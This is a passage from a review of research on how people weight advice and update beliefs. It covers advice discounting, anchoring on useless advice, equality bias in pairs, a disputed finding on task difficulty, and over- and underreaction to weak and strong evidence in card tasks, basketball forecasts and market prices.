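The same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether 0.58 was too much. One source of advice was the average answer from viewers in the contestant's hometown, usually hundreds or thousands of people. This average missed the truth by 21% of the response scale, exactly as much as the contestants did. Averaging had removed the viewers' individual errors but not the errors they shared. If their errors had been independent, the average would have deserved nearly all the weight. Contestants and advisors erred in opposite directions in only 30 of 147 cases, so almost any weight would have served the contestants about equally well.

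Schultze and Chen (2025) compared how 149 German and 142 Chinese students used advice in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*. In an earlier comparison, French and Japanese students had estimated facts such as the year Marilyn Monroe died, which were probably harder for the Japanese students. Schultze and Chen therefore invented a task that requires almost no general knowledge. Each student estimated the annual rainfall in 12 regions from three or six imperfect measurements. The advice was the average of three or six other measurements of the same quality, and the students knew how many measurements the advisor had.

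Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 and German students 0.37. The ideal was 0.5, so both groups moved too little. Chinese students most often averaged the two estimates, while German students most often ignored the advice. Both groups were equally good at averaging their own measurements, so skill at calculating averages does not explain the difference.

Schultze and Chen think a greater appreciation of compromise in collectivist cultures could explain the result. However, the two groups of students may also have differed in ways other than culture. The German students, for example, were five years older on average. The seven-point gap is also small compared with the variation within a country. In published studies with German participants, average weights range from below 0.2 to almost 0.8.

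Both groups also reacted too little to the quality of the advice. Doubling the advisor's measurements from three to six raises the benchmark weight on advice by 17 points, for example from 50% to 67% if the judge has three measurements. German students increased the weight they gave the advice by only 9 points, and Chinese students by only 5.

### Why do people discount advice?

Yaniv suggests that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember something from a history lesson that supports that date, whereas the advisor's answer of 1830 comes without reasons. This would explain why the students who knew more discounted advice more, since they had more reasons to remember. It would also explain why the students in his third study gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed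 towards the truth, since they may have half-remembered something that supported it.

Alternatively, people may move too little because they believe they are better judges than others, as many believe they are better drivers. Yaniv doubts this, because such a bias would not explain why the weight people give advice depends on how much they know and how good the advice is. The argument is not conclusive, since someone can overrate herself and still notice that she knows less about some topics than about others.

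The rainfall task is a better test because it removes most of the uncertainty about the advisor. In a first study with 83 German students, Schultze and Chen varied the number of measurements from zero to five for both judge and advisor. The students knew that the advisor was a computer simulation that used its measurements as an average participant would, and that it would guess at random if it had none.

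| Measurements available | Benchmark weight | Average weight given |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for judge and advisor | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| None for the judge, at least one for the advisor | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| At least one for the judge, none for the advisor | 0 | 0.08 |

With equal numbers of measurements, neither a lack of reasons nor a belief in one's own superiority does much to justify discounting, but the students still discounted by six points. In the comparison with China, where the students also could not see the advisor's individual measurements, the Germans' weight with equal numbers was 0.38, about what Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advisors, whose reasons are usually unknown. If missing reasons were the main cause, these students should have discounted much less.

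The second row of the table is more striking because these judges had guessed blindly and still gave their guess 11% of the weight. They had no evidence to remember and no reason to think they knew more than the advisor. That looks like anchoring, in which people start from their first number and adjust too little. But part of the 11% may be an artefact, because Schultze and Chen reset any advice weight above 1 to 1. Careless judges who stopped a little short of the advice therefore lowered the average, and those who went a little past it did not offset them.

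*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) compares people who revise their own estimates with people who combine the estimates of others. The first group often ignored advice, while the second usually averaged, although both received the same feedback on the estimates' accuracy. That feedback should weaken an unjustified belief that one estimates better than others, so the belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The contrast fits both anchoring and Yaniv's account, because people combining others' estimates have no first estimate of their own to hold on to and no private reasons for either number. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) likewise argue that having an opinion biases how people weigh the opinions of others.

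The experiment by Love and colleagues shows that people can discount advice even when they see how good it is. In the first phase, the recommendations were off from the true proportion by 0.75 percentage points on average, while people's own first answers were off by about 3. People saw the correct answer after every round, yet their revised answers were still off by 1.6. Copying the recommendations would have halved that error, and people who could see this record did not need to know the advisor's reasons to do so.

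Caution about the advisor could still be one reason people move too little. Love and colleagues restored the recommendations to their original accuracy after a phase of poor ones, but the average weight people gave them recovered only to 0.46, compared with 0.57 at the start. People's own answers had improved slightly by then, which would justify giving the recommendations a little less weight. But their revised answers were worse than in the first phase, so they were trusting the recommendations too little. Such lasting suspicion would also explain why people treat an unknown advisor much like a bad one.

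These explanations are compatible, and some evidence supports several at once. A comment in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* cites research by Julia Minson in which pairs combined their opinions well when they could exchange reasons. Hearing an advisor's reasons gives judges the information Yaniv says they lack and lets them check whether the advisor is trustworthy.

### Is it sensible to be cautious?

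In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery argues that it is too narrow to call people irrational for discounting advice in an experiment where every advisor is honest, because they bring habits from a world in which trusting the wrong person can do them serious harm. People may have evolved, or learned from their culture, to assume that their own information is more reliable than someone else's. Jaquiery's computer simulations show that this assumption could evolve, but not that it did.

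The benchmark formula shows roughly how much caution would be reasonable. Suppose the judge and an honest advisor each have a typical error of 10 coins, and their errors are independent. If one advisor in ten secretly shifts his estimate by 30 coins, up or down with equal probability, the average squared error of the advice rises from 100 to 190, and the benchmark weight falls from 0.5 to 100/290, or 0.34. That is slightly less than the weight people give to advisors they know nothing about.

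A judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.34 has a typical error of 7.4 coins if every advisor is honest, compared with 7.1 if she had averaged. If one advisor in ten is misleading, her error is 8.1 instead of 8.5. Discounting advice therefore adds 0.3 coins of error when all advisors are honest and removes 0.4 when some are not, so it is a reasonable habit for someone who cannot tell which situation she is in.

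Jaquiery tested whether people adjust this caution to the advisor. Participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors. They were told that one would always give the best advice possible and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer", but a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before they revised their estimates. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one.

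The advice was wrong by about 8 years and the participants' first answers by 19, so the ideal weight on the advice was roughly 0.85 if the errors were independent. The average weight of 0.67 is still below that. But when the trusted advisor's answer was far from their own, participants moved almost all the way to advice they rated as honest. An assurance of honesty may therefore remove much of the discounting where it would most reduce accuracy. The study was small, with 17 people in the analysis and 15 in the comparison of the two advisors, but it repeated the result of an earlier experiment with the same design.

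It is also easier to show that a warning makes people suspicious than to show that suspicion explains ordinary discounting. The simulated rainfall advisor had no motive to mislead anyone, and the students knew exactly how it worked. If caution made them discount its advice, they must have been cautious out of habit, even though they had nothing to fear. Jaquiery's theory allows for this, which makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain discounting whether or not people have a reason for distrust.

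## When do people give poor advice too much weight?

Advice that contains no information has a benchmark weight of zero, so any movement towards it is an overcorrection. People move their estimates towards worthless advice even when they know it is worthless, though probably not far. Skilled people also tend to weight a less skilled partner's opinion nearly as heavily as their own. Researchers have often claimed that people also rely too much on advice when a question is hard, but little evidence for this remains.

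### Advice that judges know is worthless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges made numerical estimates and then saw advice introduced as useless. The judges still moved systematically towards the advice when they revised their estimates.

Perhaps the judges didn't believe what the researchers told them. A participant might reason that nobody would show her a number that had nothing to do with the question. An earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (roughly, "The overuse of invalid advice"; Schultze, 2010), provides some evidence for this. The advice there supposedly consisted of random numbers from a computer. Judges still gave it some weight, partly because they misperceived how valid it was.

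The later experiments controlled for how much judges intended to use the advice, and the judges' estimates still shifted toward it. Schultze and colleagues therefore attribute the shift to anchoring, on the advisor's number instead of the judge's own. They also found that this involuntary part of the shift did not depend on the quality of the advice. That fits anchoring better than trust, since a judge who moves because she trusts an advisor should move further when the advisor is better.

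Anchoring can therefore work in both directions. A judge's own first estimate may keep her from revising enough, as it seemed to do in the rainfall task, while the advisor's number pulls her toward it. If that pull is equally strong for good and bad advice, it does harm only when the advice is poor. Suppose it adds 0.08 to the weight a judge means to give. If she means to ignore a worthless number, she gives it a weight of 0.08 instead of 0. But if she means to give only 0.35 to an advisor who is as accurate as she is, the pull raises the weight to 0.43, which is closer to the 0.5 his accuracy warrants.

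Schultze and Chen's students gave a weight of 0.08 to advice from a simulated rainfall advisor that they knew was guessing at random. Even that weight may be slightly too high if the usual practice of resetting negative weights to 0 kept careless answers from cancelling out.

Giving a meaningless number a weight of 0.08 adds little error. Suppose a judge's typical error is 10 coins, and the number is typically 40 coins from her estimate, in a direction unrelated to the truth. That weight raises her typical error to about 10.5 coins, while a weight of 0.2 would raise it to 12.8.

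Other experiments also suggest that people can move towards a number without believing in it. *Advice taking under uncertainty* compares advice with arbitrary anchors in four experiments. People gave the anchors less weight, but the anchors still shifted their final judgments. How far people moved was related to how confident they felt when the number was advice, but not when it was an anchor, which suggests that they did not regard the anchors as informative.

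It is less clear how a number can influence someone who has dismissed it. One traditional explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, report no evidence for this one-way adjustment. The explanation also fits advice awkwardly, because a judge already has her own estimate to start from.

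Schultze suggests instead that the advice changes what comes to mind. Someone given 1830 as the date of the Suez Canal may ask herself whether it could be right and look for facts that fit, such as other engineering projects of the period. If she decides to ignore the advice, she still has those facts in mind, and they make an early date seem more plausible.

People may also try to correct for bad information when they would do better to ignore it. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter asked 159 people to estimate the cost of building a house from two construction firms' quotations, some of which were invalid. Participants tried to process the invalid quotations and correct for them later. That works only if a person knows how far each invalid quotation has moved her estimate, which she doesn't need to know if she ignores it from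 the start.

People are very sensitive to the information in front of them but poor at asking whether they should use it. Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, call this weakness "metacognitive myopia" and consider it a more radical source of error than egocentric discounting.

Outside the laboratory, bad advice rarely comes with a warning. If people can't fully ignore a number after an explicit warning, they will probably give it more weight without one.

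### Partners of unequal skill

Most poor advice is worse than the judge's own estimate but not worthless, so it should get some weight. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied how much weight people give such advice in pairs whose members differed in skill.

Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes an experiment in which researchers put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs, with a screen between the partners. On each of 256 trials, a faint target appeared in one of two successive displays. Each man said which display he thought contained it and how confident he was. If the partners disagreed, the researchers picked one of them at random to make the joint decision.

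In a study of pairs of men by Mahmoodi and colleagues, the more skilled partner was right in about 70% of disagreements, but when he had the final say he yielded more than 40% of the time. The less skilled partner was right in only about 30%, and yielded about 50% of the time. The two men behaved almost as if they were equally skilled, which the researchers call "equality bias".

If the better partner knows only that he is right in 70% of disagreements, he should never yield, and the pair will then be right in 70% of them. Medical Xpress says that he should have yielded 30% of the time, because that is how often the other man was right, but if he yields at random in 30% of disagreements, the pair is right in only 58%. If he yields in 40%, this falls to 54%.

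The men also knew how confident their partners were, so yielding was sometimes sensible, and their decisions were probably better than if they had yielded at random. The yielding rates alone therefore can't show exactly how far each man was from the best policy. But Mahmoodi and colleagues also estimated the weight each man gave his partner's opinion, compared it with an optimal weight, and reached the same conclusion.

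When two people average their estimates, the more accurate person gives the other's estimate too much weight, while the less accurate person gives too little. Suppose a woman and a man estimate the number of coins in a jar. Her estimate is typically off by 5 coins and his by 10, and their errors are independent. She should give his estimate a weight of 0.2, and he should give hers 0.8. If they simply average, she overweights his estimate by 0.3 and he underweights hers by the same amount. Averaging reduces his typical error from 10 to 5.6 but raises hers from 5 to 5.6, so she would do better to keep her own estimate than to average.

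A study that pooled the two of them would miss this. Their average weight and their average benchmark are both 0.5, so they would appear to be giving advice the right weight.

The bias persisted when the men saw how well each of them was performing and when they earned money for correct joint decisions. It also persisted when the researchers widened the performance gap by secretly making the task harder for the weaker partner.

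The study found no significant differences between the three countries, but it could easily have missed some, since it averaged only about 33 participants per country, all of them men. It is therefore weak support for Medical Xpress's claim that equality bias is a universal human trait, and other research on pairs has found the opposite problem. In *Two to Tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) report four studies of quantitative estimates in which partners gave each other's estimates too little weight, especially when the estimates were far apart. Telling partners how accurate they had been did not lead them to give each other's estimates more weight.

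The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. Someone estimating a quantity can move a little towards a partner's estimate, or not at all, and most people in advice experiments move too little. The visual task had only two possible answers, so when partners disagreed, they had to choose one partner's answer. Taking turns is an easy way to seem fair, but it gives the weaker partner too much influence.

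The procedure also affects how much weight people give poor advice. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs gave too much credit to the less reliable partner when they made private decisions before agreeing on a joint one. When the same pairs negotiated straight away, the more reliable partner dominated, as he or she should have. Committing to an answer first, as judges always do in the standard advice experiment, may encourage people to see two competing positions that each deserve a share of the weight. However, the result comes from joint decisions and might not apply to a judge who decides alone.

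The way partners express confidence also affects how much a skill gap hurts their joint performance. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member, even when the same person was always the weaker one. This disadvantage disappeared when partners communicated their confidence through the experimenters' non-verbal system. But pairs with similar abilities gained less from that system than from talking freely.

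People may give poor advice too much weight when they work in small groups. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that group members tend to match each other's stated confidence. If the weaker partner sounds as sure as the stronger one, the stronger one can no longer use confidence to tell when to yield.

### Do people overuse advice on hard questions?

*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), a working paper, describes two studies in which people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. This happened whether they received the advice automatically or had to ask for it. Researchers often cite a later paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore (2007) for the claim that difficulty makes people overweight advice.

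Moore is no longer sure of this finding, which would be one of the most useful in the field if it were true, because it would identify a common situation in which people overcorrect. In November 2024, he wrote in Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data for both studies. The statement is part of a project in which Gino's co-authors say who handled the data for their joint papers. Moore has never had access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

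Moore also reported that a replication failed to confirm the findings, and said he was unsure whether the paper's claims are true. Because he cannot check the original data, there is little evidence to counter the failed replication, so the 2007 paper is no longer good evidence that people overuse advice on hard questions. Still, one failed replication does not prove the claim false.

Other findings need the same check. Gino and Schweitzer (2008) cite another of Gino's studies for the claim that people give more weight to advice that is costly to obtain. The claim may well be true, but before relying on the study, readers need to know who handled its data and whether anyone else has reproduced the result.

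Better evidence supports the weaker claim that people use advice more when a question is hard. In three preregistered online experiments, about 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and revised their estimates. In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 0.15 more weight on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. In their meta-analysis, Bailey and colleagues similarly found higher weights for uncertain or subjective questions than for those with a definite answer.

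The first two photograph experiments show that people use advice more when the task is harder, but the experiments could not have detected overweighting. The advice was always the correct answer, so the benchmark weight was 1 and people could only improve by moving closer to the advice.

How far a judge should move toward advice on a hard question depends on whether the question is also hard for the advisor. Suppose both normally have a typical error of 10 and their errors are independent, so the advice deserves a weight of 0.5. If a harder question raises only the judge's error to 20, the advice deserves a weight of 0.8, but if it raises both errors to 20, the weight should stay at 0.5.

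Difficult questions could lead people to give advice too much weight. A judge can feel her own uncertainty but may not realise that the advisor is struggling too. If both have a typical error of 20 and she gives his advice a weight of 0.8, her final error will be 16.5, compared with 14.1 if she had averaged the two estimates. This mistake is plausible, but existing evidence does not show that people generally make it. Researchers could test for it by making questions harder for both people and measuring each person's accuracy.

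### Politeness, shared blame and status

People may also follow poor advice for social reasons. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, collects several suggestions from earlier research. Harvey and Fischer thought that people might make at least a token adjustment toward the advice because an advisor who feels ignored may not help again. Sniezek and two colleagues described an unwritten contract in which the advisor and the recipient have obligations to each other. Advisors often see their advice as help and expect the recipient to follow it.

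Some apparent overcorrections may be reasonable. A manager who moves her sales forecast slightly towards a colleague's poor guess makes the forecast less accurate, but she may get better information from him next time. The benchmark weight doesn't include this benefit because it is based only on the expected error of the current estimate.

Politeness does not explain the laboratory results well, though. As Treffenstädt points out, the "advisor" in many experiments is a series of computer-generated numbers or a set of answers from an earlier study. Ignoring them would offend nobody. Participants might still want to please the experimenter, but if the experimenter has said that the advice is useless, they would do so by ignoring it. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, it also made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer.

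Despite these results, people may still bring a habit of politeness into the laboratory, or politeness may influence them more when the advisor is in the room. The equality bias study is better suited to detecting politeness because the partners were real. Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, told Medical Xpress that people may be reluctant to take sole responsibility for a group decision. He also suggested that more skilled people may want to avoid excluding their partners, while less skilled people may want to feel relevant. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that treating everyone as equal may help a group avoid conflict.

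The experiments did not test these motives directly, and the existing results are mixed. Paying the men for correct joint decisions did not remove the bias. This could be because they cared more about fairness or blame than about a modest payment, but it could equally be because they couldn't judge how much better one of them was. Politeness less easily explains why negotiating straight away made the better partner more dominant, since open negotiation gives people more opportunity to offend each other.

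Status could also lead people to give poor advice too much weight. Gino and Schweitzer cite others' research showing that people are more likely to take advice from known experts, and from advisors who are older, better educated or more experienced than they are. This is sensible when advisors with these traits are more accurate, but it becomes a mistake when a senior person gives an opinion on something they know little about.

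People might follow a recognised expert's poor advice because they wrongly believe he is accurate, or because they think they are supposed to. Soll and Larrick suggested that a social norm may lead people to accept even low-quality advice from such an expert. Measuring the weight of advice can't show which reason applies. An experiment could tell some judges that the expert will see their final estimates and tell others that he won't. If judges move further toward his advice when they expect him to see their estimates, the difference can't come from what they believe about his accuracy.

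### Weights vary less than advisors do

People respond to the quality of advice, but usually less than they should. In the rainfall task, the students gave advice a weight of 0.08 when they should have ignored it and 0.44 when they should have given it 0.5. If the weight rises steadily between those two points, students would overweight advice that should get less than about 0.29 and underweight advice that should get more.

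If the judge's and advisor's errors are independent, advice deserves a weight of 0.29 when the advisor's typical error is about 58% larger than the judge's. A judge who uses that weight would therefore give too little weight to an advisor who is only slightly worse than the judge, and too much only to one who is considerably worse. This helps explain why most experiments find undercorrection, since they usually supply advice about as good as the judge's own estimate or better.

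Bailey and colleagues found that people gave an average weight of 0.32 to advice from advisors described as poor. By the same calculation, that weight is too high only if the advisor's typical error is more than about 46% larger than the judge's, so the description alone does not show whether people overweighted the advice.

In the last of the three photograph experiments, the advice was correct for half of the questions and twice the true number for the other half. People gave the inflated advice only about 11 points less weight than the correct advice when the advice supposedly came from a crowd, and about 14 points less when it supposedly came from an algorithm.

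People who never learn the right answers may not distinguish good advisors from bad ones at all. In *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an experiment from a doctoral thesis, participants estimated the years of historical events with help from two simulated advisors. One gave answers close to the truth and was off by about 4 years on average, while the other gave answers close to the participant's own estimate and was off by 17. On most trials, the second advisor's answer was just the participant's answer plus random noise, so it deserved no weight.

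To compare the two advisors fairly, the experiment included some trials on which both gave the same kind of advice, neither accurate nor close to the participant's answer. On these trials, participants who received no feedback gave the accurate advisor a weight of 0.60 and the agreeable one 0.65. Those who saw the right answers gave the accurate advisor 0.67 and the agreeable one 0.29.

On many of these trials, the advice was as far from the truth as the participant's own answer but on the opposite side, so moving halfway to the advice would have been exactly right. The 0.65 therefore doesn't measure overweighting by itself. Still, the figures suggest that people who got no feedback had not learned which advisor to trust. The comparison included only 29 people, 15 of whom got no feedback.

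Someone who can't tell good advisors from bad ones has little choice but to treat them alike. Suppose a judge's typical error is 10, and her advisor is equally likely to be someone with a typical error of 5 or someone with one of 15. If their errors are independent of hers, she should give the better advisor a weight of 0.8 and the worse one 0.31. If she doesn't know which one she has, her best policy is to give the advice a weight of 0.44, which is too much for the worse advisor and too little for the better one.

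Ignorance of advisors' accuracy can't fully explain the pattern, because the students in the rainfall task knew how many measurements each advisor had, and Mahmoodi and colleagues showed the men how well they and their partners were doing. Feedback made little difference to those men, although it helped participants in the dates experiment a great deal. It also failed to increase the weight that partners gave each other in the studies by Minson and colleagues. The people in both of these cases worked with a real partner, whereas the advisors in the dates experiment were simulated. People may find it easier to discount advice from a simulated advisor than from a person they are working with, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the gap in accuracy between the two simulated advisors was unusually large.

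## Why do people revise too much on weak evidence?

People vary the weight they give advice less than advisors vary in quality, and they treat other evidence similarly. In experiments with playing cards and basketball scores, people revised too much when the evidence was weak and too little when it was strong. Betting and stock-option prices show a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues (2025) explain this by assuming that people usually know which way evidence points but not exactly how strong it is.

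### A middling guess

Suppose a computer picks one of two decks at random. The green deck contains 55% spades and 45% diamonds, and the purple deck contains the reverse. The computer shows a player one card from the chosen deck, and it is a spade. The player can easily see that the spade favours the green deck, whose probability rises from 50% to 55%. If the decks had been split 90 to 10, a spade would have raised that probability to 90%.

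A player who understood only the direction would have to give the same answer in both cases. If she answered 64%, she would overshoot by 9 points with the weak card and undershoot by 26 points with the strong one.

Most people can tell roughly how strong evidence is. If they know their impression is rough, they have good reason to shift it towards the strength they would expect of such evidence. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. The adjustment can be the best they can do, like giving a middling weight to an advisor of unknown quality, even though someone who could judge the evidence perfectly would do better.

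The model measures the strength of evidence, S, as the natural logarithm of a ratio: how likely the evidence is if one possibility is true, divided by how likely it is if the other is true. A spade is 55/45 times as likely to come from the green deck when the card is weak, so S is 0.20. With the strong card the ratio is 9 and S is 2.20. Bayes' rule adds S to the logarithm of the player's odds. Under some assumptions about how impressions vary, people will on average act as if the strength were:

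k × S^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, and it falls as people's impressions get noisier. In their first card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues estimated k at 0.88 and β at 0.76. The table converts the curve with these values back into probabilities.

| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Perceived strength ÷ true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
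| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

The weakest card seems more than twice as strong as it is, but this error moves the answer by less than one percentage point. On this curve, a single card causes an overshoot of at most about 1.5 points, while the 90% card causes an undershoot of 7 points.

Small overshoots can still add up. Suppose someone hears ten independent hints, each right 52% of the time, and all ten point the same way. She should end at 69%. If she revises after every hint and follows the curve each time, she will end at 78%. But how much people revise also depends on how the hints arrive. Participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

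### Cards and basketball

The first experiment had 500 participants, recruited online. Each played 12 rounds with decks of 337 or 1,665 cards, sizes chosen to make the proportions awkward to calculate. The correct answers ranged from about 50.5% to 95%.

Almost everyone revised in the right direction, but people revised too much when the card was less than 60% reliable and too little when it was at least two-thirds reliable. The fitted curve puts the switch at 64%, but the data show clear over-revision only below 60%. Earlier researchers had rarely tested evidence that weak. A 2019 review covered 21 papers on problems of this kind, and none of the papers that gave people a single clue used one less than 60% reliable. This helps explain why the review almost always found that people revised too little.

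When the two decks were identical, so that the card gave no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. The participants were therefore not simply reluctant to leave their answer unchanged. By contrast, useless advice shifts people's estimates even after a warning.

A follow-up with another 500 people added more decks, so the green deck's starting probability was sometimes a third or a quarter. The pattern was the same and, if anything, stronger. The largest overshoot on the follow-up's fitted curve was about 3 points.

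If noisy impressions cause the error, people with noisier impressions should make it more often, and the results roughly match this prediction. The pattern was stronger in earlier rounds, among people whose answers were more erratic, and among people who did worse on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. It also seemed stronger among people who said they were unsure of their answers, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

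Questions about cards and percentages can feel like a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of a hypothetical professional game. The fans learned the score, the time left and each team's current chance of winning. They then heard whether the team with the ball had scored, and gave a new probability. The correct change in probability came from a calculator built on past games.

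A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than an early one. The fans knew this but underestimated the difference. They treated events in the first quarter as about 1.6 times as strong as they were, and events in the fourth quarter as less than two-thirds as strong as they were. They switched from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter. Their sensitivity to strength (β) was 0.41, lower than the card players', even though they knew the subject well. The calculator gives only estimates, but they would have to be wrong in opposite directions early and late in the game to create this pattern.

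### Testing forecasts without knowing the right answer

Outside such experiments, researchers can still use Augenblick and Rabin's test for excess movement. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p). The two should match on average.

A forecaster might move her estimate from 50% to 70% and back, twice. Each of the four changes is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so her total movement, measured as the sum of the squares, is 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the changes did not reduce it overall.

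She may have revised correctly, even though this looks like overreaction. Suppose each piece of news is an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. One clue should take her from 50% to 70%, and an opposing clue should take her back. When she is at 70%, the next clue has a 42% chance of opposing the last one. If it does, her movement is 0.04 and her uncertainty rises by 0.04, an excess of 0.08. If it agrees, which has a 58% chance, she rises to 84%. Her movement is 0.02 and her uncertainty falls by 0.08, a shortfall of about 0.06. The excess and the shortfall cancel out when weighted by their chances.

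Among forecasters who see four such clues and revise perfectly, about 18% will return to 50% after the second clue and again after the fourth, so one such path doesn't show that a forecaster made an error. But ten perfect forecasters working on unrelated questions would all follow this path only about 3 times in 100 million. The test needs many paths because it relies on clues agreeing with each other as often as expected.

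Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard version of their test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take 19 paths like this one. Their cutoff for a single path is 2.69, so a forecaster who swings between 50% and 70% would have to do so 68 times before she looked suspicious on her own.

When a forecaster changes her probability from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). This is positive when she moves back towards 50%, and always zero when she starts there. The test therefore can't detect a mistake in the first step away from 50%, which is the only step in the first card experiment. If a player answers 60% when the card warrants 55%, her movement and the fall in her uncertainty are both 0.01. Her mistake shows up only after she learns which deck it was, when her final jump to 0% or 100% produces an average movement of 0.25,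 although she had only 0.24 of uncertainty left.

Random slips in reporting a probability also increase movement. They are unlikely to explain the 20% excess among the geopolitical forecasters, because they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when a forecaster's estimate is 50%. The excess was also fairly stable for each forecaster. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

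This form of the test works only for probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of estimates of a quantity, however erratic, could be rational for someone with the right evidence. To test estimates of quantities such as the number of coins in a jar or the year AI will reach some milestone, researchers also need to know how uncertain the person was.

### Betting and option prices

The price of a bet implies a probability, so a contract that costs 25 cents and pays $1 if a team wins implies a 25% chance of winning. Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to more than 5 million such prices from about 260,000 sporting events. They did not know how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left in the game as a rough guide.

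In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games, when events are weak evidence of who will win, and too little towards the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it came for the fans in the experiment. Augenblick and Rabin had used betting prices from the same exchange and found only about 5% too much movement overall, but errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an average.

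Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gave a similar result for 1996 to 2018. Their prices imply probabilities that the index will finish within various ranges on a fixed date. Months before that date, the daily news resolved almost no uncertainty, but the implied probabilities kept moving. They moved less than uncertainty fell only in about the last ten trading days.

Prices in these markets are a poor record of what any individual believes because they depend on who is trading. Option prices also reflect how much investors will pay for protection against a crash, though adjusting for that hardly changed the result. Noise in prices or a tendency to forget earlier information could add movement early on, but neither would obviously cause the shortfall in movement near the end. The experiments are better evidence about why individuals overreact, and the markets suggest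 that the pattern can survive when mistakes cost real money.

### Is complexity the real cause?

The card experiments have only two possible answers. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, think people react differently when they have more possibilities to consider. In their model, people first focus on the possibility that best fits what they have just seen, which usually causes overreaction. They then process the evidence imprecisely, which causes underreaction.

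In their example, a good asset has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one has a 30% chance. If both are equally likely at first, a price rise makes the good asset 70% likely. If there are also three intermediate assets, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five are equally likely at first, a price rise should lift the good asset only from 20% to 28%. But the good asset still fits a price rise best, so it attracts the most attention and people give it too much probability.

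Ba and colleagues tested this with bags of coloured balls. People generally underreacted to the ball they saw when there were two equally likely bags, but with three bags most people overreacted, at every mixture of colours tested. The overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11. It also grew when the researchers made it harder to pay attention to all the bags, which supports their explanation.

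Adding possibilities also weakens the evidence. A price rise is 2.3 times as likely with the good asset as with the bad one, but only about 1.6 times as likely with the good asset as with the other four on average. On the curve from the first card experiment, evidence of that strength would cause only slight overinference, so weakness alone doesn't explain well what Ba and colleagues found. In their data, imprecise processing explained nearly all the predictable errors with two bags, but only 36% in more complex problems. Adding attention to the explanation raised that share to 92%.

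Augenblick and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. When there are two possibilities, noisy impressions are enough to explain the switch from overreaction to underreaction. When there are several, which possibility the evidence brings to mind also matters, and people can overreact even to fairly strong evidence.

### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

The wording of the question can matter even when the evidence stays the same. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told people about a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average, and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both figures. After seeing one month's growth, people estimated the probability that the firm was good on some occasions and forecast the next month's growth on others.

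If the firm has a 57% chance of being good, its expected growth is 57% of 100, or 57, so people should give the same number for both. But when they judged the chance that the firm was good, they underreacted in 61% of their answers and overreacted in 24%. When they forecast its growth, they underreacted in only 40% and overreacted in 53%.

Suppose the monthly figures have a standard deviation of 100, both kinds of firm are equally common, and people see growth of 80. The right answer to both questions is about 57. In the forecasting task, 12% of answers simply repeated the latest figure, which here would be 80. Another 21% treated the firm as certainly good or certainly bad, which here would give a forecast of 100. People rarely did either when judging the firm. Their most common response in that task, at 30% of answers, was not to revise at all.

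People seem to revise too much because they use whichever number looks most like the answer requested, not because the extra step of arithmetic is difficult. When Fan and colleagues showed people their own probability for the firm while they made the forecast, so that they only had to convert it, the gap barely changed. It disappeared when the researchers reworded the forecasting question so that the answer no longer looked like the figures on the screen.

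This limits what the card experiments can show. The evidence was equally strong in both tasks, so a theory based only on the strength of evidence can't explain why people reacted so differently.

### Forgetting what was already known

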